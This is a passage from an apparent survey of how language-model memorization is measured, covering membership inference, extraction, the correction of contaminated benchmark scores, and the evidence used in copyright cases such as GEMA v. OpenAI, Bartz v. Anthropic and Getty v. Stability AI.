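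LiRA measures how much training changes a text's loss, while extraction depends on how probable the text is after training. In the earlier LiRA example, a text had an average loss of 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.2 in models that weren't. A 50-token suffix with those losses would have probabilities of e^−100 and e^−110, or about 4 × 10^−44 and 2 × 10^−48. Training made the suffix about 22,000 times as probable. LiRA may detect that change, but the suffix is still too improbable to extract.

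Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between membership inference and extraction attacks and conclude that the two capture different signals. Their experiment shows that a text can be detectable without being extractable, which supports only part of this conclusion. The model was small and saw each text once, so very few texts were extractable, and the comparison covered only texts with very high LiRA scores. Both conditions could hide a relationship that exists in larger models or across a wider range of texts.

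### Membership scores as a filter for extraction

Extraction attacks often use membership inference to decide which outputs are genuine training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested how much this helps. It used 1,000 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model generated 20 candidate suffixes for each prefix, and the researchers ranked the candidates using 11 different scores.

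The more elaborate scores ranked candidates hardly better than plain likelihood did. With the best method of generating candidates, likelihood ranked the correct suffix first for 50.8% of the prefixes, and Min-K%, the best of the other scores, did so for 51.0%. The results were similar for seven other models. On 15,000 passages, the best score beat likelihood by 0.2 percentage points.

The scores were more useful for deciding whether to accept the top candidate. Plain likelihood distinguished right from wrong candidates with an AUC of 0.826, while S-ReCaLL, which compares a suffix's loss with and without its prefix, reached 0.879. Tiwari and colleagues make a similar comparison between a suffix's probability after its own prefix and after random ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, S-ReCaLL would accept about 208 of the 508 correct suffixes and 25 of the 492 wrong ones. About 89% of the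 accepted suffixes would be right, compared with 51% without the filter, but the attacker would reject more than half of the correct suffixes.

An AUC of 0.88 is far above the results of fair membership tests on single documents, but the negative examples here are the model's own mistaken continuations, not documents it never trained on. The passages also came from a competition whose organizers chose them to be fairly easy to extract. The experiment therefore shows that membership scores can confirm an extraction, but it doesn't show that they can be used to determine whether a model trained on an arbitrary document.

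Min-K%++ did much worse, with an AUC of 0.557, possibly because of its formula. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, the likely token scores only 0.1. In the earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.2 scored 2 because it was the most likely of many. A memorized suffix consists mostly of tokens with probabilities near 1, so it can score lower than a wrong guess made of tokens that were only the most likely of many. This problem matters less when the memorized suffix is compared with unseen human texts, which contain many tokens that the model gives a low probability.

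Al Sahili and colleagues also trained a classifier on all the scores together, which raised the AUC from 0.873 for the best single score to 0.913. The scores therefore contain somewhat different information, but the gain does not prove that they measure different properties, because part of the difference could be random error, which combining scores tends to reduce.

### The same strings in opposite orders

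*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) found that different measures of memorization often rank the same texts in different orders, which suggests that they are not all versions of one quantity. The experiments covered 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, and ten artificial languages. The researchers generated each language's strings from a set of grammar rules, so they knew exactly how often each string should occur and could rule out that the models had seen the strings before.

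They compared three definitions of when a model has memorized a string:

- The recollection measure requires the model's loss on the string to fall below a fixed threshold.
- Counterfactual memorization requires the loss to be lower than in a model that has trained for the same time without the string.
- Contextual memorization, which the paper introduces, requires the loss to be lower than the lowest value that a model trained without the string ever reaches.

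The score for contextual memorization is the relative difference:

score = (lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

In an invented example, a common string has a loss of 0.15 in a model trained on it and a lowest loss of 0.16 in a model that was not. For a rare string, the corresponding losses are 0.40 and 1.00. With a recollection threshold of 0.2, only the common string counts as memorized. However, the contextual score is 0.06 for the common string and 0.60 for the rare one, so the contextual measure ranks the rare string as more memorized.

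The measures also disagreed on real models. By the recollection measure, Mistral-7B memorized the most frequent of three strings in one language first, after 6 passes through the data, and the other two after 10 and 12. By the other two measures, it memorized the least frequent string first. Frequent strings use the grammar's common rules, which the model can learn from other strings, so training on a frequent string itself adds less.

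The exact order depended on the language, and Ghosh and colleagues report an exception to the reversal. But the measures gave different starting points for memorization in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text. Increasing the training set from 16 to 1,024 strings also raised the recollection measure but lowered the other two.

These results seem to contradict Hubble, where more copies generally meant more memorization, but the texts got their copies in different ways. In the artificial languages, as often on the web, the most frequent strings are also the most predictable. Hubble assigned the number of copies at random, which removed that link. Tests that agree in Hubble may therefore disagree on ordinary training data.

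### Four texts and four tests

The next table applies this reasoning to four texts. Its entries are predictions from the studies above, not measurements. The retraining column compares the model with one trained on the same data minus one copy of the text or, in the last row, minus the paraphrase.

| Text | Extraction with greedy decoding | Plain loss | Retraining without one copy | 13-token search of the training data |
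|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you very much" in a private letter | Often succeeds | Very low | No visible difference | Cannot run: too short |
| A blog post that occurs once | Usually fails | Close to that of unseen posts | Small difference | Finds it |
| A software licence with thousands of copies | Succeeds | Very low | No visible difference | Finds many copies |
| A test question that occurs only as a paraphrase | Usually fails | Close to that of unseen questions | Small difference at most | Finds nothing |

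The phrase was certainly in the training data, and a low loss correctly indicates this. But it does not show that the model trained on this particular letter, because the model would have learned the same words from any other letter containing them.

The search is the only reliable test for the blog post, and usually only the developer can run it. LiRA might detect the post, and extraction is possible. Al Sahili and colleagues extracted about half of their test passages, each of which had only one exact copy in the training data, but the competition organizers had chosen those passages to be easy to extract.

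The licence is the clearest case of memorization in the table, but retraining without one copy would not reveal it. The near-duplicates that Meeus and colleagues tested had the same effect. Retraining without any of the copies would produce a large difference. LiRA has the same weakness if other copies remain in the training data of every reference model.

The search misses the paraphrased question, and a partial-prompt test might flag it only because its ending is predictable. The best evidence would come from comparing the model's performance on that question with its performance on similar unseen ones. In Hubble, even that comparison would have detected nothing for MMLU, though it would have detected the details in the paraphrased biographies.

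Extraction and plain loss agree on all four texts. Retraining without one copy gives nearly the opposite results. The search results fit neither pattern because the search examines the data instead of the model.

### One quantity or several

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, make the best case that the tests share a single core. They argue that most memorization scores and attacks ask whether the model gives a text more probability than some reference would. Their general formula is:

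excess = average over the tokens of [log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference)]

The tests then differ mainly in their choice of reference. If the reference assigns every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the formula equals the negative loss plus a constant. If the reference is a general language model, ordinary English no longer counts as memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a model trained in the same way on the other half of the data, so anything a model can learn from either half cancels out.

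The choice of baseline makes a large difference for "thank you very much". The model trained on the novel had an average loss of 0.04 on those four tokens. Its excess is about 10.3 per token compared with equal probabilities over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only about 1.25 compared with the model that was not trained on the novel, because most of the first figure comes from general patterns of English that both models learned.

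Two measurements can share a formula but measure different quantities if they use different references. For example, a hut on a mountain is higher above sea level than a tower in a valley, but the tower is taller when measured from the ground. Changing the reference also reversed the order of the strings that Ghosh and colleagues tested.

Alternatively, the tests may disagree because they measure the same quantity with different sensitivity. If so, any text that passes a demanding test should also pass the more sensitive ones, and no two tests should reliably rank texts in opposite orders. The Wikipedia passages in Hubble fit this explanation, since loss changed before exact reproduction did. The result from Hayes and colleagues also fits, because LiRA could be more sensitive than extraction. The reversals in the artificial languages, the near-duplicates and the paraphrased biographies do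 not fit.

There is also a mathematical argument against converting one measure into another. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) considers scores, such as loss, that depend only on the probabilities a model gives each token after the text's own earlier tokens. It proves that, for these scores, neither counterfactual memorization nor extractability puts a limit on the other.

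Loss and extraction tests can give different results for the same text. Training on a secret 40-digit key might narrow each digit from ten equally likely values to two, so the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. That is clear counterfactual memorization, but the key is still hard to extract because it is one of about a trillion equally likely candidates. Conversely, a model might produce a secret only after an unrelated trigger phrase, while the secret's probability after its own opening words stays the same. Extraction with the trigger would succeed, but loss measured without the trigger would not reveal the memorization.

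The proof rules out a general conversion formula, but it does not show how often the measures diverge in practice. Che and colleagues note that the trigger case requires someone to control the training run, so it is unlikely to arise by accident. The experiments are better evidence about ordinary models than the proof is.

Together, the results suggest that these measurements capture several separate properties with a common cause: how probable a text is under the model, how much training on the text raised that probability, and whether the model can use its content in another form. More copies of a text in the training data usually increase the first and often the others too, so the three can look like a single property in an experiment that varies only the number of copies.

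## What contamination does to a benchmark score

People use a benchmark score to predict how well a model will do on similar questions it has not seen. Contamination makes that prediction less accurate only to the extent that it changes the score. Finding test questions in the training data does not show how many more questions the model got right because it was trained on them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 300 were in the training data. The model answers 95% of those 300 correctly and 60% of the other 700. It gets 285 + 420 = 705 right, a score of 70.5%. The inflation is:

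inflation = contaminated share × (accuracy on contaminated questions − accuracy the model would have had on them unseen)

Nobody can observe the last quantity after training. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Accuracy on the 300 if unseen | True score | Inflation | Error from dropping the 300 and reporting 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (easy questions) | 70.5% | None | 10.5 points too low |
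| 60% (ordinary questions) | 60% | 10.5 points | None |
| 40% (hard questions) | 54% | 16.5 points | 6 points too high |

Dropping the contaminated questions gives an accurate score only if they are as hard as the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they tend to be easier, because specialists write hard questions in controlled settings and those questions circulate less. But contaminated questions can also be hard, like the almost impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks that first made OpenAI suspicious. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on tasks they saw in training, but does not estimate how many points this added to any score.

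The same amount of contamination can inflate some benchmarks much more than others. In their study of reasoning models, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, and another on 15,000 clean examples. The contaminated model's average score was 10.8 points higher. It scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.7% for the clean model, but both scored 77.5% on problems from the 2023 AMC, an easier competition. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, had a higher average than either.

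### Estimating the clean score

A developer who has spiked the training data can try to estimate what the model would have scored without contamination. Wei and colleagues tested this with a pair of Hubble models. The perturbed model supplied the answers to contaminated questions, and the standard model showed what those answers would have been otherwise. Each simulated test had 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated.

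The corrections use two predictions for each question. One is c, the probability that the question is contaminated. The researchers obtained it from the question's Min-K%++ score, using the spiked questions to convert scores into probabilities. The other is q, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. They based it on how confident a different model, Qwen3 8B, was in the correct answer. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the three estimates of the clean score are:

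- Reweighting: Σ(1 − c)y / Σ(1 − c)
- Imputation: the average of q
- Combination: the average of cq + (1 − c)y

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, with c = 0.8 and q = 0.4. Reweighting keeps the correct answer but counts it as a fifth of a question. Imputation ignores the answer and gives 0.4 of a point. The combination gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. With perfect predictions in the 1,000-question example, reweighting would give 60% however hard the contaminated questions were. If those questions were hard, the other two methods would give the correct 54%.

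The next table shows the root-mean-square errors on MMLU, in percentage points. This type of average gives large errors extra weight. In the last two columns, the contaminated questions had 64 or 256 copies and were all easy or all hard.

| Method | Random questions, 1 copy | Random questions, 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
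| Reweighting | 1.7 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combination | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

Under heavy random contamination, the uncorrected score was about 13.1 points higher than the clean one on average, and the combination removed most of that error. With a single copy, there was little inflation to correct. When the contaminated questions were easy, every correction made the score less accurate, because the model would have answered nearly all of those questions correctly without having seen them. This matters in practice if *The Benchmark Ceiling* is right about which questions leak.

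The errors for easy and hard questions come partly from q. Averaged over all questions, Qwen3 8B's predictions were accurate to within a point, but they were off by about 16 points for easy questions and 15 for hard ones. No method was best in every case. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, heavy random contamination produced an error of 24.0 points. The combination reduced it to 9.1, but imputation alone reduced it to 1.4.

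Calibrating c takes as few as ten spiked questions, while calibrating q takes several hundred clean ones. Developers would also like to calibrate once and apply the result to benchmarks they did not spike. Wei and colleagues tried this by calibrating on Wikipedia passages, using reweighting with plain Min-K%. The table gives the errors under heavy random contamination.

| Benchmark | No correction | Calibrated on the same benchmark | Calibrated on Wikipedia |
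|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| PopQA | 24.0 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 5.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| HellaSwag | 5.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Calibration on Wikipedia worked well for the first three benchmarks but hardly helped on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a passage. When each contaminated HellaSwag question had only one copy, calibration raised the error from 0.9 to 5.7 points. With Min-K%++, calibration on Wikipedia didn't change any of the errors.

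### Benchmarks that require a written solution

These experiments used questions with short answers, many of them multiple-choice. To recite a full solution, a model has to reproduce a long series of tokens without a mistake. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, which has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set.

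Contamination lowered the loss at far fewer copies of the test set than it took to raise the score. In almost every model, a single copy brought the test loss below the level the researchers extrapolated for unlimited training on the clean data. Scores stayed close to those of clean models up to about 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100. Accuracy never exceeded 0.04% when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the inflation in these models came entirely from recitation.

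Further training reduced the effect of contamination in two ways:

- Training for longer on fresh web text diluted the copies. It lowered the test-set loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones.
- Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test-set loss of models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those with more. Yet on problems with changed numbers, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning to handle new problems while forgetting the old solutions, so a worse result after fine-tuning can mean that the score has become more honest.

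Temperature, which controls how random sampling is, also had a large effect on scores. A value of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with at most 10 copies, but reduced the scores of some heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400. Each additional token is another chance for an error, as with long suffixes in extraction tests.

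The risk is not the same for every token, though, because a memorized solution becomes easier to continue as more of it appears. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token at position t usually follows this pattern:

loss at t ≈ E + A / t^α

If E is clearly above zero, every additional token carries some risk of error, and the chance of completing the solution falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the total loss stays finite however long the solution is, so a heavily contaminated model can recite very long solutions. A higher temperature effectively lowers α, which can remove this ability.

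Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for contaminated models. That may be too optimistic, since high temperature also halved the scores of models with little or no contamination. The models they tested could solve almost no problems without memorization, so the experiment cannot show how much real ability a stronger model would keep at high temperature.

The study also found a scoring error as large as many contamination effects. Widely used evaluation software from the research group EleutherAI scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70% until the researchers helped correct it.

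### Comparing with a fresh test

Someone without access to the training data can write new questions of the same kind and see how far the model's score drops. The drop equals the inflation from contamination only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones.

The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 problems written to resemble the school mathematics questions in GSM8K. Its designers matched the two sets on human success rate, number of steps and size of answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to show larger drops, which suggests memorization. But Braun points out that the drops are also consistent with imperfect matching, or with GSM1k being harder in some way its designers did not measure.

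A clean model can help to measure the difference in difficulty:

inflation = (old score − new score) for the tested model − (old score − new score) for a clean model

*CoEval* (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights to memorize 200 science questions. Before this training, the model scored 62.5% on those questions and 53% on 100 fresh ones, a gap of about 10 points. Afterward, it scored 100% and 74%, a gap of 26 points. The increase in the gap, about 16 points, is the estimated inflation. Using only the scores on the memorized questions would have given 37.5 points, but part of that rise was real improvement, since the score on the fresh questions also rose by 21 points.

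Without a clean model for comparison, the error in estimating score inflation can be large. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared scores on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording made the questions harder. After subtracting a clean model's gap, they estimated an average inflation of 18.7 points in models deliberately trained on test questions. Their estimate for models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training questions was −1.2 points.

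#### New numbers in old problems

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of fresh questions. A language model turns each problem into a template, a generator of valid numbers and a program that computes the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a question about n apples and k given away, with the answer n − k. The table shows average scores for 16 leading models on the original problems and on fresh versions.

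| Benchmark | Original | Fresh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used, so it serves as a control for difficulty. Scores on it barely changed after the rewriting, which suggests that the rewriting does not generally make hard problems harder. The drop on AIME was also twice as large for problems that had been public longer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the specific AIME problems.

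This is good evidence, but each AIME year has only 30 problems. The reported 95% interval for AIME 2024, a drop of 11.4 to 17.0 points, covers variation between models but not between problems. If the new numbers happened to make a few problems harder, all 16 scores would fall together. Versions written by two other language models produced similar drops, so an unlucky set of numbers is unlikely to be the cause. The original problems could still have unusually convenient numbers. As a more decisive test, the researchers propose repeating the procedure on problems published after all the models were trained. If contamination caused the drops, scores on those problems should not fall.

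Comparing scores on two separately built benchmarks gives much weaker evidence of contamination. A model's lower score on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified does not measure contamination, because Pro's tasks are longer and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of them are broken.

#### Scores and rankings

Many readers use benchmarks only to compare models, and the ranking would not change if contamination raised every model's score equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models twice, once on the original questions from four benchmarks and once on paraphrased versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 points.

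Despite the paper's title, this result does not show that the public models' scores are inflated, because subtracting a baseline removes any inflation the models share with it. The data fit equal inflation about as well as they fit very little inflation. The models also date from around 2024. Among the newer models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the correlation between original and fresh scores on AIME 2024 was 0.81, and one model fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. Contamination can therefore affect rankings, especially on a small, famous benchmark where the top scores are close.

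### Questions that are only similar

All these estimates rely on the assumption that contamination has left some questions unaffected. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* challenges that assumption by examining semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose essentially the same task as a test question in different words. A model that learns to solve such an example can also solve the test question.

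The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later training data. They retrieved the closest matches by embedding and had a language model judge whether they were semantic duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Standard text-matching filters combined would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

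The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the candidates sampled for it were duplicates. For CodeForces, the judge examined at least 100 candidates per problem. A 1% error rate would produce a false match for 63% of problems, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second, stronger model that the researchers used to check the matches.

To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, gave the clearest result:

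| Training | Score on the duplicated half | Score on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| Semantic duplicates (closest version) | 85.8% | 86.2% |

The model improved by about 20 points even on questions with no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. Its score on another set of detective stories did not improve, but that score was near chance throughout, so a gain might not have shown up. In a more realistic experiment, half the questions had four semantic duplicates each among 10,000 training examples, the rate estimated for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than models trained on clean data.

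Results differed on other benchmarks. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On MBPP they raised scores on the other half by 7 points, but they also raised scores on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, by 12 points, which looks more like a real gain in skill. The fine-tuning examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the improvement on MuSR may come from learning to reason better about such stories.

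Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite, that gains vanished as soon as the wording changed. Their models were at least 20 times smaller and learned from repeated exact copies during pretraining, so both results can be right.

If contamination spreads in this way, the 60% in the opening example is itself too high. Suppose training on the 300 leaked questions raised accuracy on the other 700 from 50% to 60%. The score would still be 60% after dropping the 300, and comparing the two groups would miss the 10-point gain they share. Wei and colleagues deliberately leave such gains uncorrected because they regard them as part of generalization. That is reasonable for someone who wants a model to answer more MuSR-type questions, since the model has become better at them, but the 10 points are inflation for someone who uses the score to measure reasoning in general.

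## What the measurements can show in a copyright case

Copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copying it. A developer may copy a work when collecting training data, when storing it in the model's weights, and each time the model outputs part of it. Each stage raises a different legal question and needs a different kind of measurement. Lemley and Cooper report more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the training, but a growing number concern the output.

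| Legal question | What to measure | Most useful evidence | What remains for the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work for training? | Membership | Training records, or a search of the data | Whether the law permits the copying |
| Are the weights a copy? | Memorization | Extraction, or probabilities compared with matched controls | How easily the text must come out |
| Is an output a copy? | Text overlap | A comparison that leaves out unprotected material | Whether the remaining similarity is substantial |
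| Does the model harm the market for the work? | Extraction under realistic conditions | Attempts and cost with safeguards on, and frequency in ordinary use | Whether the output could replace the original |

### Copying for training

Membership inference has mattered little in the best-known cases, because the parties agreed on what was in the training data or the record showed it. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the Munich Regional Court's (LG München I) judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI did not dispute that its models had trained on them. If a developer denies using a work, a membership score is poor proof, since nobody can establish its false-positive rate for that work. Access to the training data, a planted string or a long extracted passage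 would be much better evidence.

In the United States, the argument is mainly about fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the new use has a different purpose and how it affects the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges in California held, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training language models was fair use. Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Also in 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research platform on a rival's summaries of court decisions. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court did so mainly because Ross was developing a substitute for the rival's product.

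Plaintiffs have also used memorization to attack the fair use defence for training as a whole. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* quotes an account of the plaintiffs' expert's theory from a hearing in *Bartz*. The theory is that training compresses the books' expression into the model, which then only repeats it, so the use has no new purpose. The measurements do not support this general claim. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, although it trained on both.

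### Are the weights a copy?

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stably enough recorded that someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary. If a model's weights meet this definition, making them is infringement unless a defence applies, even if no user sees the text. Anyone who downloads an open model makes another copy, so a company that publishes its weights faces more liability than one that keeps them on its own servers. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and developers have no reliable way to remove a single book from a trained model.

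Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it, because the weights must encode whatever someone can reconstruct from them. Filtering the output changes what users see but not the weights. The copy may still be lawful under fair use.

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to ask how easily the work can be extracted. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in some of these cases. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce *Harry Potter* from a few opening words, with the same result every time, and they think a court would treat this as similar to a stored file. The same procedure extracts none of *Sandman Slim*, so as far as anyone can now tell, the model holds no copy of that book in any legally meaningful sense.

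It is less certain whether a model has stored a passage that it produces about once in 1,000 attempts. The model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it can't have stored the other 999 outputs. Similarly, a person can write any novel in Microsoft Word, but Word doesn't contain every novel. If the model composes the other 999 outputs, it seems inconsistent to say that it had stored the one that matches. On this view, the weights hold only what the model needs to make a copy, and the copy doesn't exist until the model outputs it.

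Lemley and Cooper also give a reason to doubt this argument. Each of the other outputs might have a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the matching passage 100,000 times as probable as any of them. Microsoft Word does not make one novel more probable than another. Beam search may also return the passage every time, so the same weights could count as ingredients under one decoding rule and as a copy under another. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether the weights count as a copy will depend on the model, the work and the state of extraction research. It would be odd if a better search method could turn unchanged weights into a copy, but courts can only judge the evidence they have.

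Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, argue that successful extraction does not show that the weights are a copy. A PDF is a copy because ordinary software can open it, but an encrypted PDF with the same information arguably isn't one if nobody has the key. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file with special tools, because it takes deliberate effort and prior knowledge, such as the opening of a passage. They add that US courts have usually required a deliberate act for direct liability, and that here the user may be the one who performs it.

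Lemley and Cooper reply that the prompt affects whether memorized text appears, but not whether training put it in the weights. They have the better evidence here, because tests on books the model hasn't seen show that a prompt alone can produce little of the text. But these tests can't settle whether text that takes special effort to recover should count as a copy, because that depends on the law's definition. On that question, both papers give weight to how easily someone can retrieve the work.

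These positions lead to different results for *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% can be extracted within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition covers whatever anyone can reconstruct by any method, so the share that can be shown to be a copy could grow as methods improve. Lemley and Cooper's test would probably cover only the passages that take little effort to extract. Haviv and colleagues would not accept either percentage as proof that the weights are a copy.

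Average extraction rates are of little use to a court because results vary between books, as Cooper argued in a 2025 talk, *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models* (also the title of a 2026 paper by Lemley, Cooper and colleagues). He concluded that measurements of individual books do not clearly favour either plaintiffs or defendants.

Measuring every book separately takes a lot of computing power. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take over a thousand years of GPU time. Developers therefore can't easily identify the memorized works and license only those. Differences in how much a model memorizes each book could also complicate a class action, because the class would include many authors whose books the model has barely memorized.

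### How courts have ruled on the weights

In its November 2025 judgment, the Munich court considered the evidence for memorization in detail. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song and then for its chorus and verses, with web search switched off. Some tests used custom versions of the chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all song lyrics. The answers contained changes, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognizable.

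OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the output. To show that a prompt could do this, it submitted one with 13 small puzzles, each with a one-word answer. One asked for six times six, and another for an electrical device with rotor blades. Together, the answers formed two lines from each of two of the songs. The court thought this example supported GEMA, because GEMA's own prompts were much simpler. A control using text written after the model's training would support the same conclusion, because the puzzle method works equally well on such text, whereas a request for the lyrics of a song from that period should fail.

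The court relied on three findings: the lyrics were in the training data, simple prompts produced recognizable versions of them, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It did not use a matched control or a false-positive rate. That is reasonable for several verses of a song, but it would be risky for a single line of common phrases.

The court also described a method for cases where the training data is unknown. The tester checks whether the model is highly confident in its output, using perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). High confidence would be much weaker proof without a baseline from comparable unseen text.

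LG München I held that the weights contained reproductions of the lyrics. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is a copy of a song despite discarding some of the sound, and did not require anyone to locate the lyrics in them. In its view, text can be a reproduction even if retrieving it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. This is broader than the test Lemley and Cooper expect in the United States. But the court also described the model as able to generate probable sequences that recognizably reproduce the lyrics, so it is unclear whether the ruling would extend to a memorized passage that no realistic number of attempts would produce.

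Memorization also affected whether OpenAI could rely on a German exception that permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that the exception covers copies made while assembling the training data, but not copies that remain in the model after training. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to pay damages. An appeal is pending at Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

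The same court largely ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the case concerned six well-known musical works, which Suno had undisputedly used for training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that GEMA had repeated some prompts more than 100 times, but the court still considered them simple. The court therefore judged simplicity by what a prompt contains, not by how often someone has to use it. If a prompt has a 3% chance of reproducing a work on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. Bristows adds that the court applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use, unlike the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. CMS reports that the judgment is not yet final.

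In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the court said that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

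Lemley and Cooper point out that the London case involved a different model, a different medium and different evidence. A typical image's limited effect on the weights also does not show how the model treats an image with many copies in the training data. Haviv and colleagues cite other researchers who extracted close matches of specific photographs from image generators. They also describe how Getty's lawyers got the model to reproduce Getty's trademark by writing prompts that imitated the exact wording and structure of Getty's captions. A tester who does this may have to show that ordinary users would write similar prompts.

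US courts have rejected claims that a model is automatically a derivative work (an adaptation) of everything it trained on. As of Lemley and Cooper's 2026 article, the courts had not decided whether the memorized parts of a model are copies. The US Copyright Office thinks they can be, but Lemley and Cooper note that it cites no case law.

### Memorized or looked up

A chatbot that searches the web can copy an article from a search result without having memorized it. Such a copy isn't evidence of whether the model's weights store the article, though it may still infringe copyright.

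The distinction comes up in commentary on *ANI v. OpenAI*, a case brought by an Indian news agency. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the Delhi High Court's ruling as a narrow escape for OpenAI and as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material is infringement.

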